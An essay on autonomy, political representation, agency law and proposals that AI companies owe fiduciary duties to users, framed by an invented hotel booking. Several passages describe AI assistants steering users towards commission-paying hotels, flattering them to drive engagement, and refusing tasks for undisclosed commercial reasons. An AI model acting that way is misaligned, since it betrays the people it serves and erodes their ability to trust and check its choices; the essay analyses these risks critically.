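# Personal autonomy and being represented by AI agents

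## What it means to act for someone and to govern oneself

Representation is an arrangement in which one party, the representative, acts for another, the principal, as a lawyer acts for a client or a member of parliament for a constituency. The representative can be a human being, a company or a piece of software. Software first took on this role to a significant extent with AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out multistep tasks toward a goal a user gives them. OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes how Operator ordered groceries, reserved tables and booked flights by typing and clicking in a web browser.

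People have personal autonomy when they govern their own lives by reasons and values they accept as their own. Representation can affect autonomy because a person who hands a choice to a representative may keep control of the outcome or lose it.

An invented booking shows where the difficulty lies. A traveller asks an AI assistant, a consumer product that advises or acts for its user, to book three nights in Lyon at "a hotel near the station, under €180 a night, with breakfast". Three rooms come up:

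- The station hotel costs €172 a night. It meets every word of the request, though the rooms face the tracks.
- The courtyard hotel costs €195 and breaks her limit. But on eight of her last ten trips she named a limit and then paid a little more for somewhere quiet, and if she went through the listings herself she would almost certainly take this one.
- The suburban hotel costs €98 with breakfast and lies twenty-five minutes away by tram. In January she told the same assistant that she was resolved to save €3,000 by the end of the year. Over three nights this room saves her €222 against the station hotel and €291 against the courtyard.

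Each room is the right answer by some standard. A representative that follows instructions books the station hotel. One that chooses what the principal would have chosen, a standard that lawyers call substituted judgment, books the courtyard. One that works by the best-interests standard, choosing what is best for the principal whatever she would have chosen, books the suburban room. (Courts and doctors use the last two terms when someone must decide for a patient who cannot.)

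The standards overlap. Anyone deciding whether a fifteen-minute walk counts as "near" the station has to guess what she would want or what would be good for her. She also said in January, in general terms, that she was resolved to save money, so a defender of the suburban room could argue that it follows an instruction too. The assistant could ask her, which is sensible for one hotel, but asking about fifty errands a week would use up the time she hoped to save.

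### Accounts of autonomy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom, the ability to act on one's desires, from autonomy, which concerns whether those desires are one's own. A person can be autonomous overall but not in one part of her life, as when a smoker cannot quit. Most accounts set conditions of competence, such as the ability to reason and control oneself, and conditions of authenticity, which are meant to identify the motives that are really hers.

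Handing over a choice does not by itself undermine autonomy. A person who follows someone else's advice, or even a command, still acts on her own judgment that she should follow it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out. Reath (1998), in *Normative dimensions of autonomy*, adds that critical reflection can lead an autonomous person to take on binding obligations. The disagreement is about which ways of handing over a choice count as governing oneself.

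Harry Frankfurt starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. The traveller wants a quiet room, and she may also want, or not want, that desire to be the one that moves her. Frankfurt holds that she acts freely when she identifies wholeheartedly with the desire she acts on. He was writing about freedom of the will, but other philosophers adopted his theory as an account of autonomy. On this account, which is permissive about delegation, someone who wants an assistant to pick her hotels and is content with that desire governs herself in delegating, even if she gives hotels no further thought.

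But Frankfurt's account also raises a problem for substituted judgment. Suppose the traveller would pick the courtyard hotel because she likes quiet courtyards, but wishes that this taste did not move her and that she were the sort of person who would pick the suburban hotel. An agent that booked whatever she would pick would then be acting on a desire she disowns, even if it predicted her choice perfectly.

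Critics have asked what it means to identify with a desire. If it means acknowledging the desire as part of oneself, an addict can identify with an addiction. If it means approving of the desire, people are not autonomous in any trait they regret. The higher desire may also come from pressure or self-deception, and checking it would take a still higher one, which starts a regress. Partly in response, Gerald Dworkin dropped the requirement of identification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he instead requires the capacity to ask whether one identifies with a desire. On that view, the traveller need not review each booking as long as she can still ask whether she wants a program to arrange her trips, though an assistant that never shows her the alternatives gives her few occasions to ask.

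John Christman judges whether a desire is authentic by how it came about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, his test counts a desire as authentic if the person did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. In later work, Christman asks whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on its history, either by judging it negatively or by recoiling from it. The test answers a common objection to Frankfurt, that a hypnotist could implant both a desire and the person's endorsement of it.

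Influence can be milder than hypnosis. Suppose the traveller's taste for courtyard hotels grew over two years in which an assistant put such hotels at the top of every list because they paid its maker a commission. If she would recoil on learning this, the taste fails Christman's test, and a representative that chooses as she would is only acting on a preference that somebody else gave her. Paul Benson found a weakness in this test: people absorb some norms so deeply that they would not resist them even if they saw exactly how they had acquired them. A traveller who doesn't mind the commission may therefore have no objection on reflection, or the influence may have left her unable to object.

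A person's beliefs about her assistant also affect whether she has authorised what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy includes an argument that if someone is mistaken about what she is authorising, then in a sense she has not authorised it. If a traveller believes that a list ranks hotels by how well they suit her, but it ranks them by commission, she has agreed to something other than what she is getting.

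The conditions described so far concern only the person's own mind. Joseph Raz is among the philosophers who also require that her circumstances offer an adequate range of real options. (He also has an account of when it is justified to defer to another's judgment.) Delegation can widen or narrow that range. An assistant that searches four hundred listings can show her rooms she would never have found. One that shows her only the three hotels under contract with its maker doesn't interfere with her thinking, but it limits what she can choose, and her happy endorsement of one of the three does not make up for that. The options must be significant, however, so a short list of jobs or flats might reduce someone's autonomy, while a short list of hotels hardly would.

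Relational accounts look more closely at a person's social surroundings. Feminist philosophers objected that older theories pictured the autonomous person as self-sufficient. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar sorted those criticisms into five kinds, and they are the usual reference for the relational accounts that replaced the older theories. On causal versions, relationships build up or stunt the abilities that self-government needs, while on constitutive versions, social conditions are part of what autonomy is. On both, a person can depend on others and still be autonomous. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, mentions Joel Anderson's idea that autonomy needs "scaffolding", which includes the built environment and technology. A good AI assistant could be part of that scaffolding.

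Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife is a hard case for all of these accounts. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job, and tends not to form interests of her own. Andrea Westlund notes that on Frankfurt's account she may well be autonomous, because she is wholehearted about deferring. Many feminists resist this conclusion. Marilyn Friedman would say such a woman meets a threshold for autonomy if her deference reflects what she most deeply cares about, but would rank her below people who reject norms that devalue autonomy. Westlund herself requires that the wife be able to answer to others for her commitments. Marina Oshana requires actual power over the choices that give a life its direction, which someone this deferential gives up. If some freely chosen ways of living cannot count as autonomous, as the stricter views imply, whoever decides which ones they are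 has grounds to interfere with the people living them.

A user who takes every suggestion, and who gradually stops forming preferences about where to go or what to eat, mildly resembles Hill's deferential wife. The most useful distinction for such a person is Diana Meyers's, between episodic autonomy, the capacity to decide particular situations, and programmatic autonomy, the capacity to decide major matters such as whether to have children or pursue a career. Someone may let an agent choose every hotel for the rest of her life and keep her programmatic autonomy intact. Nearly all of these accounts could accept a delegation that is narrow, well understood and easy to end, but they disagree about broad ones.

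Another objection to the best-interests standard is paternalism, which means interfering with a person's actions or knowledge, against her will, for her own good. Booking the suburban room despite the traveller's explicit request would be mildly paternalistic. Her resolve to save weakens the objection, because the assistant would be serving a goal she set for herself. An assistant that booked the same room because its maker thinks people ought to save would not have that excuse.

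### Representation

Theories of autonomy concentrate on the person who hands over a choice. Political theory offers more about the recipient, and its standard work on representation is Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin distinguishes several senses of the word. The formal sense has two parts. Authorisation is the process by which a representative gets the position, such as an election. Accountability is the ability of the represented to punish a representative who ignores their wishes, or at least to get a response.

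Neither part sets a standard for how well the representative does the job. The traveller can appoint an assistant by ticking a box and dismiss it by deleting an app, without knowing whether it served her. Under what Pitkin calls substantive representation, or acting for another, the standard is whether the representative's actions serve the interests of the represented. Pitkin also discusses representation by symbol and by resemblance, and at times contrasts resemblance with accountability. A model fitted to the traveller's past bookings may likewise resemble her closely without being accountable to her.

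An older debate is about how much judgment a representative should use. A delegate follows the expressed preferences of the people represented, while a trustee follows his or her own view of what is best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role when he argued that the member whom Bristol elects is a member of Parliament and not of Bristol. A delegate would book the station hotel, and a trustee would book the suburban one. The courtyard hotel fits neither description well, since it departs from what the traveller said in order to match what she likes.

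Pitkin doesn't choose between the delegate and trustee views of representation. She argues that the represented must keep the power to authorise their representative and call them to account, while the representative must have room to act independently. A representative who goes against the wishes of the represented should be judged by the reasons given for doing so. An AI agent that books a hotel over the user's limit, for example, could explain in one line that the hotel is quiet and the user has paid for quiet before. Pitkin's answer relies on the objective interests of the represented, but she never adequately explains how to identify them, which is also a problem for anyone who builds an assistant to serve its users' best interests.

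### Agency in the common law

In common-law countries, the law of agency governs acting on someone else's behalf. Lawyers call the representative an "agent", a usage that long predates AI agents and is often confused with the AI sense. American courts generally use the definition in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), under which agency arises when a principal shows assent that another person shall act on her behalf and subject to her control, and that person consents. The relationship needs no particular paperwork, and the Ninth Circuit's *Agent and Principal*, a model jury instruction, covers oral agreements and unpaid representatives.

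An agency relationship exists only when all its elements are present. DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, gives the example of *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), in which the sponsors of a successful California ballot initiative wanted to defend it in federal court after state officials declined to. The US Supreme Court held that the sponsors were not agents of the state or its citizens. They owed California no fiduciary duties, and neither the state nor its voters could control how they ran the case.

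An agent, unlike an ordinary helper, has the power to change the principal's legal position. A human travel arranger given the same request would have actual authority to do what she reasonably believes the traveller wants, based on what the traveller has conveyed to her. That authority covers the station hotel, but it covers the courtyard hotel at €195 only if the traveller's habit of approving such overruns gave the arranger good reason to read the limit loosely. Even if the arranger lacks actual authority, the traveller may have to pay the €195. If the traveller led the hotel to believe that the arranger could book for her, the arranger has apparent authority, and a private limit that the hotel didn't know about does not release the traveller from the booking.

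The principal keeps control after appointing a representative. She can give new instructions and, with narrow exceptions, revoke the representative's authority regardless of the contract's terms, though doing so may breach the contract. Revocation takes effect once the representative has notice. It does not by itself end apparent authority, so a careful principal also tells the third parties involved, such as a hotel where the representative makes bookings for her. DeMott connects these requirements directly with personal autonomy, since the principal is letting someone else act with consequences for her.

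The relationship is also fiduciary, meaning that the representative has undertaken to use discretion in another's interest and owes stricter duties than a contract imposes. The duty of loyalty requires the representative to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. Under the American Law Institute's text, the representative may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the work, deal with the principal on behalf of the other side, compete with her, or use her property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes.

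Consent can lift these prohibitions if it meets certain conditions. If a hotel pays the arranger €20 for each guest, she may keep the money only if the traveller agrees after the arranger, acting in good faith, has disclosed the facts that would reasonably affect the traveller's judgment. The agreement must also cover either a specific transaction or a type of transaction to be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. The legal position is similar to that of philosophers who doubt that a mistaken authorisation counts as an authorisation.

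The duty of care requires skill and diligence. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous position paper written for a 2026 machine-learning conference, describes it as the care that comparable representatives normally exercise, taking into account any special expertise the representative claims. A representative can breach the duty of care without being disloyal, as when an arranger takes no commission but forgets the breakfast, or breach the duty of loyalty despite being skilled, as when an arranger finds an excellent room but pockets the €20.

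Loyalty also affects how an agent should read instructions, which no principal can make complete. DeMott treats the fiduciary duty as the benchmark for interpreting them, so a loyal arranger reads "near the station" in the way that serves the traveller, not the way that pays the arranger best. Kolt finds that instructions to AI agents are incomplete in the same way, and quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observes that when people leave something they care about out of an objective, the system often pushes it to an extreme. Software told to minimise the price near the station may well choose the room above the loading dock.

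The duties generally begin when the relationship does, so a company selling an assistant bargains with its future user at arm's length. DeMott reports one exception from Illinois, where a court required a commodities broker to explain its fees to prospective clients because the fees were complex and the clients could not learn about them elsewhere. Contracts can also exclude some matters from the duties. Auction houses act for the sellers who consign works to them, yet their standard terms let them cancel a sale, to the seller's detriment, if they come to doubt the work's attribution. But a bare disclaimer of fiduciary duty does not work where the agreement otherwise sets up an agency.

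An AI agent cannot be a party to any of this. It cannot form agreements, hold property or pay damages, and for that reason *Agents Aren't Agents* identifies the company providing the service as the only plausible legal representative. Even that depends on the arrangement. Someone who tells an airline's own AI agent to book her a flight under $300 is dealing with the airline's side, at best as a third party. (Whether the law should make technology companies fiduciaries of their users across the board is a separate dispute.)

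*Agents Aren't Agents* also argues that such software can never give undivided loyalty, because trainers, hosts and product builders all set rules that limit what it does for the user. That conclusion seems hasty. A human representative has only ever had to obey lawful instructions, so a rule that stops an AI agent from committing fraud takes away nothing the traveller was entitled to. She does lose something if a rule favours hotels that pay the deployer, the company offering her the product.

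### Five questions

Whatever form an arrangement takes, five questions bring out whether the software in it represents a person and what becomes of that person's autonomy.

1. Who authorised the representative, and can they withdraw? Agency law demands the principal's assent and lets her revoke it. An assistant that came preinstalled on her phone, or that she cannot leave without losing years of records, is weak on both counts.

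2. By what standard does it choose? The three hotels are three answers. A product may also switch between standards without telling anyone, following instructions on price and predictions on taste.

3. Who else can direct or pay it? Commissions are the obvious case, but a developer's training and a deployer's hidden instructions also shape the result. What matters is whether those influences can pull a choice away from the principal's interests, and whether she agreed to them knowing the facts.

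4. Can the principal see and contest what it did? If the traveller receives a confirmation for the station hotel and nothing else, she cannot tell that the courtyard existed. Being able to contest a booking includes getting a reason, and getting a remedy from someone who can pay, which in practice means a company.

5. Must others deal with it? The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld defines a representative as whoever the relevant audience accepts as one, and for a booking that audience is the hotel or its website. Apparent authority settles when a deal struck through a representative binds the principal. Whether the hotel has to strike one is another matter, and if its website turns away AI agents, the most loyal assistant in the world gets the traveller no room.

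## The proposal to make technology companies fiduciaries of their users

Under agency law, a person who agrees to book travel for someone becomes that traveller's fiduciary, but a company whose software makes the booking does not automatically become one. For the past decade, legal scholars have proposed that technology companies should owe fiduciary duties to their users. They disagree about which companies should owe these duties and what the duties would require, and some critics think the idea would do users little good.

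### From information fiduciaries to loyal assistants

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, gave the proposal its best-known form in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). Doctors learn information that could hurt their patients if it got out, and the law can forbid doctors to sell that information without violating anyone's freedom of speech. Balkin argued that online companies have much the same relationship with the people whose data they collect. He called these companies information fiduciaries.

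*Fiduciary Principles in AI* (Boine, 2023) lists four features that the legal scholar Tamar Frankel found in all fiduciary relationships. The fiduciary offers a service, usually a socially desirable one that takes expertise. To perform it, the fiduciary needs property or power from the client. Handing these over exposes the client to risk, and the client cannot monitor the work at an acceptable cost. A company whose AI agent holds a traveller's card details and picks her hotels from four hundred listings has all four features. It is still only a plausible candidate for fiduciary status, because American states differ on who counts as a fiduciary. Some courts have included spouses, friends and mortgage brokers.

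Boine borrows an example from the privacy scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards to show what a duty of loyalty adds to a duty of care. The retailer Target worked out which of its customers were pregnant, and found that they disliked coupons that revealed it knew. It kept sending the coupons but hid them among irrelevant ones, for wine glasses and lawnmower blades, so that the customers would use them. Nobody suffered the kind of injury that a duty of care addresses. But Hartzog and Richards think Target would clearly have breached a duty of loyalty to its customers, if it had owed them one, because it exploited what it knew about them for its own advantage.

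Balkin was concerned with what companies do with information. In *AI loyalty* (2020), Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues extended his idea to assistants, which also make recommendations and take actions. They wrote about Siri and Alexa but expected later assistants to book travel and negotiate house purchases. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones transparent and puts users' interests first.

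Their criteria start with removing clear conflicts of interest, such as a recommendation that pays the company behind the assistant. Where a conflict remains, the assistant should flag it prominently. Users or auditors should be able to see what the system optimises for, and preferably users could also adjust the balance between, say, price, speed and privacy. Ideally the assistant would learn a user's values from her choices and ask her when necessary. That last criterion is close to substituted judgment and would favour the courtyard hotel.

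Aguirre and colleagues don't think disclosure alone would work, because companies would bury the notices in terms of use that nobody reads or, where the law forbids that, show so many that people click them away. They propose changing how companies earn money. If revenue depends on what the assistant does, as with a commission on each booking, the company has a reason to influence the bookings. They argue that this conflict disappears if the company charges for the assistant itself, for example through a subscription or as part of the price of a phone. They present this as a break with the information-fiduciary model, which critics said let companies keep collecting data to target advertising.

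The remedy has gaps. The group acknowledges that loyal assistants might go mostly to people who can pay for them. Boine, discussing a similar idea from the law professor Ryan Calo, points out that payment helps only if the person who pays is also the person the system affects. For example, a hospital rather than the patient may pay for software that helps a doctor choose a treatment.

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman, takes a more specific approach. According to Kolt, it draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. For example, if a traveller mentions her bad knee to get a hotel room near the lift, the hotel should not tell an insurer. The approach includes a duty of confidentiality, which would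 stop an AI agent from disclosing information against its user's interests. An agent negotiating the traveller's room rate could not reveal that she is willing to pay €180.

### Khan and Pozen's objections

Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and David Pozen criticised Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). One of their objections is that, at an American company that relies on targeted advertising, a duty of loyalty to users would conflict with the duties directors already owe to the company and its shareholders. Such a company profits from collecting data and holding people's attention.

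In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) reply that firms in health care and finance already manage both kinds of duty, even though their duties to patients and clients sometimes override those to shareholders. This seems right as a point of law, since directors who obey a statute are not betraying anyone.

It is less convincing as a point about business. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, defends fiduciary duties for the developers of AI assistants but sees a difference from finance. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice she gives. A commercial assistant is trained to optimise the same measure of engagement that earns the money, and the two are hard to separate with current methods. So part of the objection survives, because the law may allow a company to be loyal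 while its business model makes loyalty unprofitable.

Khan and Pozen also found the duties vague. A lawyer's client has a case to win, but a social network has billions of users who want different things. Aguirre and colleagues concede much of this about their own proposal, asking how anyone would measure a user's best interest and what should happen if her interests conflict with each other or harm someone else. They suggest that the law could separate plain disloyalty, such as choosing a worse option that earns the maker a kickback, from imperfect service that results from nobody having specified what the user wants. Vagueness is also less of a problem when an AI agent has a definite task. If a traveller asks for a room near the station at a certain price, a court can compare the booking with the request.

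Khan and Pozen's remaining objection is that the proposal does not reduce market power. A dominant platform could owe duties to all its users and still leave them no alternative. Worse, the fiduciary label might pre-empt stronger measures. Lange responds that the duties are meant to complement regulation and competition policy, and warns against reading the proposal any other way. But Khan and Pozen are partly worried about politics. Legislators who have just passed a fiduciary law may be reluctant to break up a company as well, even if a scholar has said the two are compatible.

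### Lange's argument

Balkin's proposal covered digital platforms in general. Lange covers only AI assistants that people use over a long period and that a company hosts and maintains. Lange first criticises much of the research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, for examining the user and the assistant as a pair. The relationship has three parties, because a developer chose every feature of the assistant, from its manner to its memory, and can change any of them later. An assistant may have served the traveller well on every booking while its developer prepares an update that will make it serve her worse.

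The developer of an AI assistant has discretionary control over things central to users' welfare, including their time, attention, mental health and capacity to decide. Users are vulnerable to how the developer uses that control. They cannot inspect the training or the tests, and the steps they can take, such as changing settings or leaving, do not protect them from decisions the developer makes for its own reasons. Over time they also come to rely on the developer, because they tell the assistant about themselves and fit their routines around it.

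None of this makes the developer a fiduciary. An employer has discretion over interests central to an employee's welfare without being the employee's fiduciary. Some people become fiduciaries by entering a legal category, as trustees do, but developers fit no existing category. Lange therefore relies on a second route to fiduciary status, which depends on how a relationship has developed. The decisive fact is an undertaking, in which one party commits itself, in words or through its conduct, to serving the other's interests, and the other has good reason to rely on that commitment. Lange's central claim is that developers give this undertaking through product design. A company that builds an assistant to advise people also makes it attentive, constant and apparently concerned for them, and so invites them to rely on it.

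Once an undertaking reaches the threshold, all of the duties apply. How much they demand depends on what the company built the assistant for, how much personal information it invites users to share and how long people are meant to use it. The duties demand more of a company that offers a companion chatbot than of one that offers a productivity tool. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant reaches the threshold after months of use with custom instructions and accumulated personal context. The assistant that the traveller has used for two years would qualify, but a booking tool she opens once probably would not.

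Lange derives four duties: loyalty, care, candour and good faith. Loyalty and care mean roughly what they do in agency law, but Lange stresses that care also obliges the developer to find out what it needs to know. A user who reads one conversation at a time may not notice that she is drifting into dependence or delusion, while the developer could see the pattern in data from many users. A developer that could look for such patterns but doesn't has breached the duty, even if it could not have prevented the harm. Lange foresees that a company might choose a design that hides these patterns from it and cite users' privacy, which is legitimate if privacy is the real reason but an evasion if the company preferred not to know. A drawback of the duty is that developers have to watch their users more closely to fulfil it.

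Candour requires the developer to tell users what they need to know to protect themselves, at the start and whenever something material changes. Lange cites research on the companion app Replika, whose active users rated their bond with it as closer than their bond with their closest human friend. After an unannounced update changed the companion's behaviour, the share of user community posts about mental health rose about fivefold.

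Good faith concerns the developer's grounds for using its authority. Lange imagines a developer that decides users would be better off with an assistant that resists their requests more often. It announces the change, gives its reasons and expects to lose engagement. The change does not breach loyalty, care or candour. On Lange's account, it still breaches good faith because users signed up for an assistant, not for the developer's idea of how they should use it, even if that idea is correct. A trustee who invests profitably for a beneficiary but chooses the investments to suit her own ideology breaches good faith in the same way.

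The duty of loyalty has the most drastic consequences. A developer must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it cannot, it must stop the conflict from influencing decisions, and if it cannot do that either, it must cease the activity. A developer can breach this duty without causing harm, just as a trustee who puts trust money into a venture from which she profits is in breach even if the venture succeeds.

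Lange applies this to the measures that companies use in training. Signals that track whether users benefited create no conflict of interest. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect proxy for benefit, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes a question of loyalty if the company knows about a flaw and doesn't correct it because doing so would reduce engagement. Measures tied to retention or revenue create a direct conflict. To neutralise it, a company should separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that design what users encounter, let independent reviewers examine the training, record the basis of its decisions and make identifiable people accountable for them. These steps can work only if engineers can separate engagement from what the training optimises, and if they can't, the company has to stop training this way.

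The fiduciary proposal reaches further than the remedy that Aguirre and colleagues proposed. A company that charges a subscription earns nothing extra by sending the traveller to one hotel instead of another, but it does earn more if she renews, and flattering her may help. Training on human ratings also produces flattery, as Lange notes, whatever the company's revenue model.

Lange describes the duty in two ways, which leaves its strictness unclear. In one passage, loyalty allows a developer to act on commercial motives unless these trade the user's interests against the developer's. In another, any decision made under a conflict of interest is a breach, whatever its result. Many companies could meet the lenient version by reorganising, but few could meet the strict one with the products they now sell.

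### Whether a company can disclaim the undertaking

Suppose the app displays the message "I've found the best room for you", but the company states in clause 14 of its terms that it does not act on the traveller's behalf. According to Lange, fiduciary doctrine typically holds people to an undertaking even if the contract disavows it. DeMott's account of agency law offers some support, since a disclaimer alone does not prevent an agency if the rest of the agreement creates one. Conduct, which includes designing and running a product, can also create an agency without a written agreement.

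Still, a friendly manner is not a promise to act in someone's interest. A car buyer is mistaken if she concludes that a salesman works for her because he is attentive and seems concerned. Lange could best reply that relying on an assistant is reasonable because it does its work over months, using information that the user gave it for that purpose. This reply is persuasive for an agent that arranges someone's travel, but weak for a chatbot inside a shop's own app, where anyone can see that the shop runs it.

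Even if a product's design can create a fiduciary relationship, a contract may reduce the duties that come with it. *Agents Aren't Agents* stresses that parties can modify fiduciary duties and that courts generally uphold the changes if the principal consents, citing a 2007 case, *National Plan Administrators v. National Health Insurance*. Users of large platforms, however, consent without real bargaining power. Courts may refuse to enforce terms that abolish good faith and fair dealing, but that standard is vague, and contesting a clause about hotel bookings would cost a user far more than the room. A careful company would therefore have users agree that its assistant lists partner hotels first, rather than deny that it is a fiduciary. It might then remain a fiduciary but have little duty left to recommend the hotel that best suits the user.

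The question of disclaimers depends partly on what fiduciary duties are, which is disputed. On the contractarian view, which Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel defended in *Contract and Fiduciary Duty* (1993), they are default contract terms, the ones the parties would have chosen if they had bargained over the matter. Lange doesn't settle this dispute, and says the important point is that the duties go beyond the terms the parties actually agreed to. A contractarian can accept this when the contract doesn't address the matter, but will normally enforce an explicit term unless the consent was defective. The claim that product design overrides an explicit disclaimer therefore takes a side in the dispute.

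Legislators can avoid the problem by making certain duties impossible to waive. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of California's Talent Agencies Act, which requires agencies to hold a licence and bars them from splitting fees with employers. Lawyers and financial advisers also work under rules that a contract cannot remove. No such statute covers most of what AI agents do, such as managing email.

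### The Stanford proposal for a statute

Genasci Smith and colleagues also conclude that the duty needs legislation, and they use agency law only as a template for what it should contain. The duty would have to fall on the company, since software cannot bear one. But an agency relationship requires the principal to control the representative's actions, and the traveller who tells the software which hotel to book has no say in how the company trains it. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the common law is unlikely to extend agency to that relationship.

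This reasoning does not refute Lange, whose argument from an undertaking does not depend on agency law's requirement of control. But Lange describes how developers ought to organise themselves, and offers users no legal remedy. The Stanford authors want duties that the law will enforce, on both the developer that trained the model and the deployer that offers the agent to users. They list at least four:

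1. The companies disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions, such as a referral fee.
2. They do not let the agent steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
3. They use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions. Advertising, model training and any other use need her informed consent.
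4. They obtain her affirmative consent before certain high-stakes actions, or in sensitive areas that a statute would define, such as financial services. A general requirement of approval would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

The Stanford rules are milder on commissions than the law for human representatives. A human arranger may not keep the hotel's €20 unless the traveller gives informed consent. Under the Stanford rules, a company would have to disclose the €20 but could apparently keep it as long as the booking did not materially undermine the traveller's interests. The company could probably book a partner hotel that was just as good but cost two euros more. The rule on data is stricter. A lawyer who trades shares on a client's information breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. Under the brief, the same principle would apply to a company that gathers competitive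 intelligence from its users' purchases.

The duties would apply only while an agent acts within the authority its user has delegated. The brief takes this limit from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the US law on private pension plans, which makes someone a fiduciary only "to the extent" that they perform certain functions. For example, a company would be a fiduciary when its agent books the traveller's room, but not when it sells her a phone.

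Since Lange's duties depend on reliance that builds up over time, the two proposals would cover different people. Someone who lets an agent book a single trip would come under the Stanford statute but probably not under Lange's account. Someone who confides in a companion chatbot for a year, without delegating any task to it, would be in the opposite position. The Stanford authors would also begin with regulated sectors such as health care and finance. Hotel bookings would have to wait, although an agent that reserves a dearer partner hotel without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones is among their own examples of disloyalty. (A Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would impose a related duty.)

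### Why incentives and monitoring fit software badly

Principals traditionally use incentives and monitoring to keep their representatives loyal, but Kolt argues that neither method suits AI agents. A share of the profits or the threat of a fine works on people because they want money, whereas software maximises whatever its makers program it to maximise. They could program it to guard resources of its own, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's observation that this would create the same conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. Incentives also can't fix a lack of competence, which is often the cause when an AI agent makes a mistake such as booking the wrong room.

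AI agents are hard to monitor because of their speed and scale. Some of their tasks, such as running an online shop, are hard to judge even afterwards, and some of their actions are ones nobody would have predicted. It is also somewhat circular to ask people to check a system designed to outperform them. Other AI agents could do the checking, which Kolt considers promising but potentially dangerous.

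Most defenders of fiduciary duties place the duty on the company, which is a good answer to Kolt's point about incentives because the people who run a company do respond to fines. Kolt's point is stronger against proposals to place the duty on the software. Boine, who applies the duties to both companies and systems, translates a system's loyalty into value alignment (acting with the same interests and goals as the user) and its care into robustness (performing reliably). Fines cannot produce either unless engineers know how to build it. *Agents Aren't Agents* makes the same point about well-meaning companies, and adds that other companies may respond to the threat of liability by discarding their logs or splitting a system across jurisdictions.

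The difficulty of monitoring is an argument both for and against imposing a fiduciary duty. Frankel counted a client's inability to monitor among the marks of a fiduciary relationship, so the difficulty Kolt describes is a reason to impose the duty. But Kolt also cites the legal scholar Robert Sitkoff's view that fiduciary duties work by deterrence, and a company has little to fear if nobody can detect a breach. Genasci Smith and colleagues admit that users will rarely see when an agent has steered them, and that each would lose too little to sue. They want Congress to make companies report incidents to the FTC, including financial damage and serious departures from users' instructions. That would help with accidents, but for deliberate steering it would rely on the companies that profit from it to report themselves.

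Kolt adapts an idea from Richards and Hartzog and suggests that the law could presume disloyalty until the contrary is shown, so that an AI agent would have to explain how its actions promote the user's interests. The user would then not have to prove what she cannot see. But the presumption would work only as well as the explanations, and Kolt notes that researchers have not yet established how to tell whether AI agents accurately communicate what they "know".

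### Software that several companies direct

*Agents Aren't Agents* argues that AI agents cannot give undivided loyalty because they combine instructions from several parties. The company that trains the model sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a given text. The host adds system instructions, the firm that builds the product adds a prompt, and the user then adds a request. In agency law, a human representative may sometimes appoint a subagent, who must put the principal's interests above the representative's. Software cannot reliably do this, because the developer's instructions override the user's for safety and security.

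Rules that only keep an agent within the law are compatible with loyalty to the user. A harder problem, which the paper also raises, is distinguishing these rules from ones that serve a company's interests. Suppose the agent refuses to open a rival booking site. The company may have a security reason, it may want the commission from its partners, or the model may have misread the page. The user sees the same refusal in each case.

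Lange's partial answer is that good faith permits a developer to change an assistant to obey the law, prevent abuse or protect third parties, if that is its real reason for the change. Developers should record their reasons so that users, outsiders and regulators can examine them later. The records would let an investigator tell the security rule from the commercial one, if the company wrote them honestly.

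Lange holds that companies that share control also share the duties, so a company that controls the training owes loyalty in how it sets the goals. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. The company whose product greets the traveller by name has invited her to rely on it, but the company that trained the underlying model and licensed it out may never have dealt with her. If a company becomes a fiduciary by undertaking to act for someone, it is hard to show that the trainer did so. A statute can avoid this problem by naming both developers and deployers, as the Stanford brief proposes.

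A company's duties of loyalty to different users can also conflict. It may act for a thousand travellers who want the same forty rooms on the same night, and it owes its duties to each of them. Lange leaves this problem for later work. Agency law lets one representative act for several principals if they all consent. A broker can manage to get consent from two clients, but it is hard to get from all the strangers who use the same app.

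### Choices that loyalty leaves open

A duty of loyalty rules out some reasons for choosing a hotel but does not determine which hotel to choose. A company could book the traveller into the station hotel, the courtyard hotel or the suburban one without breaching the duty, provided it chose for her sake and not for its own profit. The proposals suggest different ways to choose. The Stanford brief refers to users' best interests within the delegated task, while Aguirre and colleagues would have the assistant learn from what users choose. On Lange's account of good faith, a developer that thinks people should save money could not switch all its existing users to the suburban hotel for that reason. This also partly answers the objection that fiduciary duties are paternalistic.

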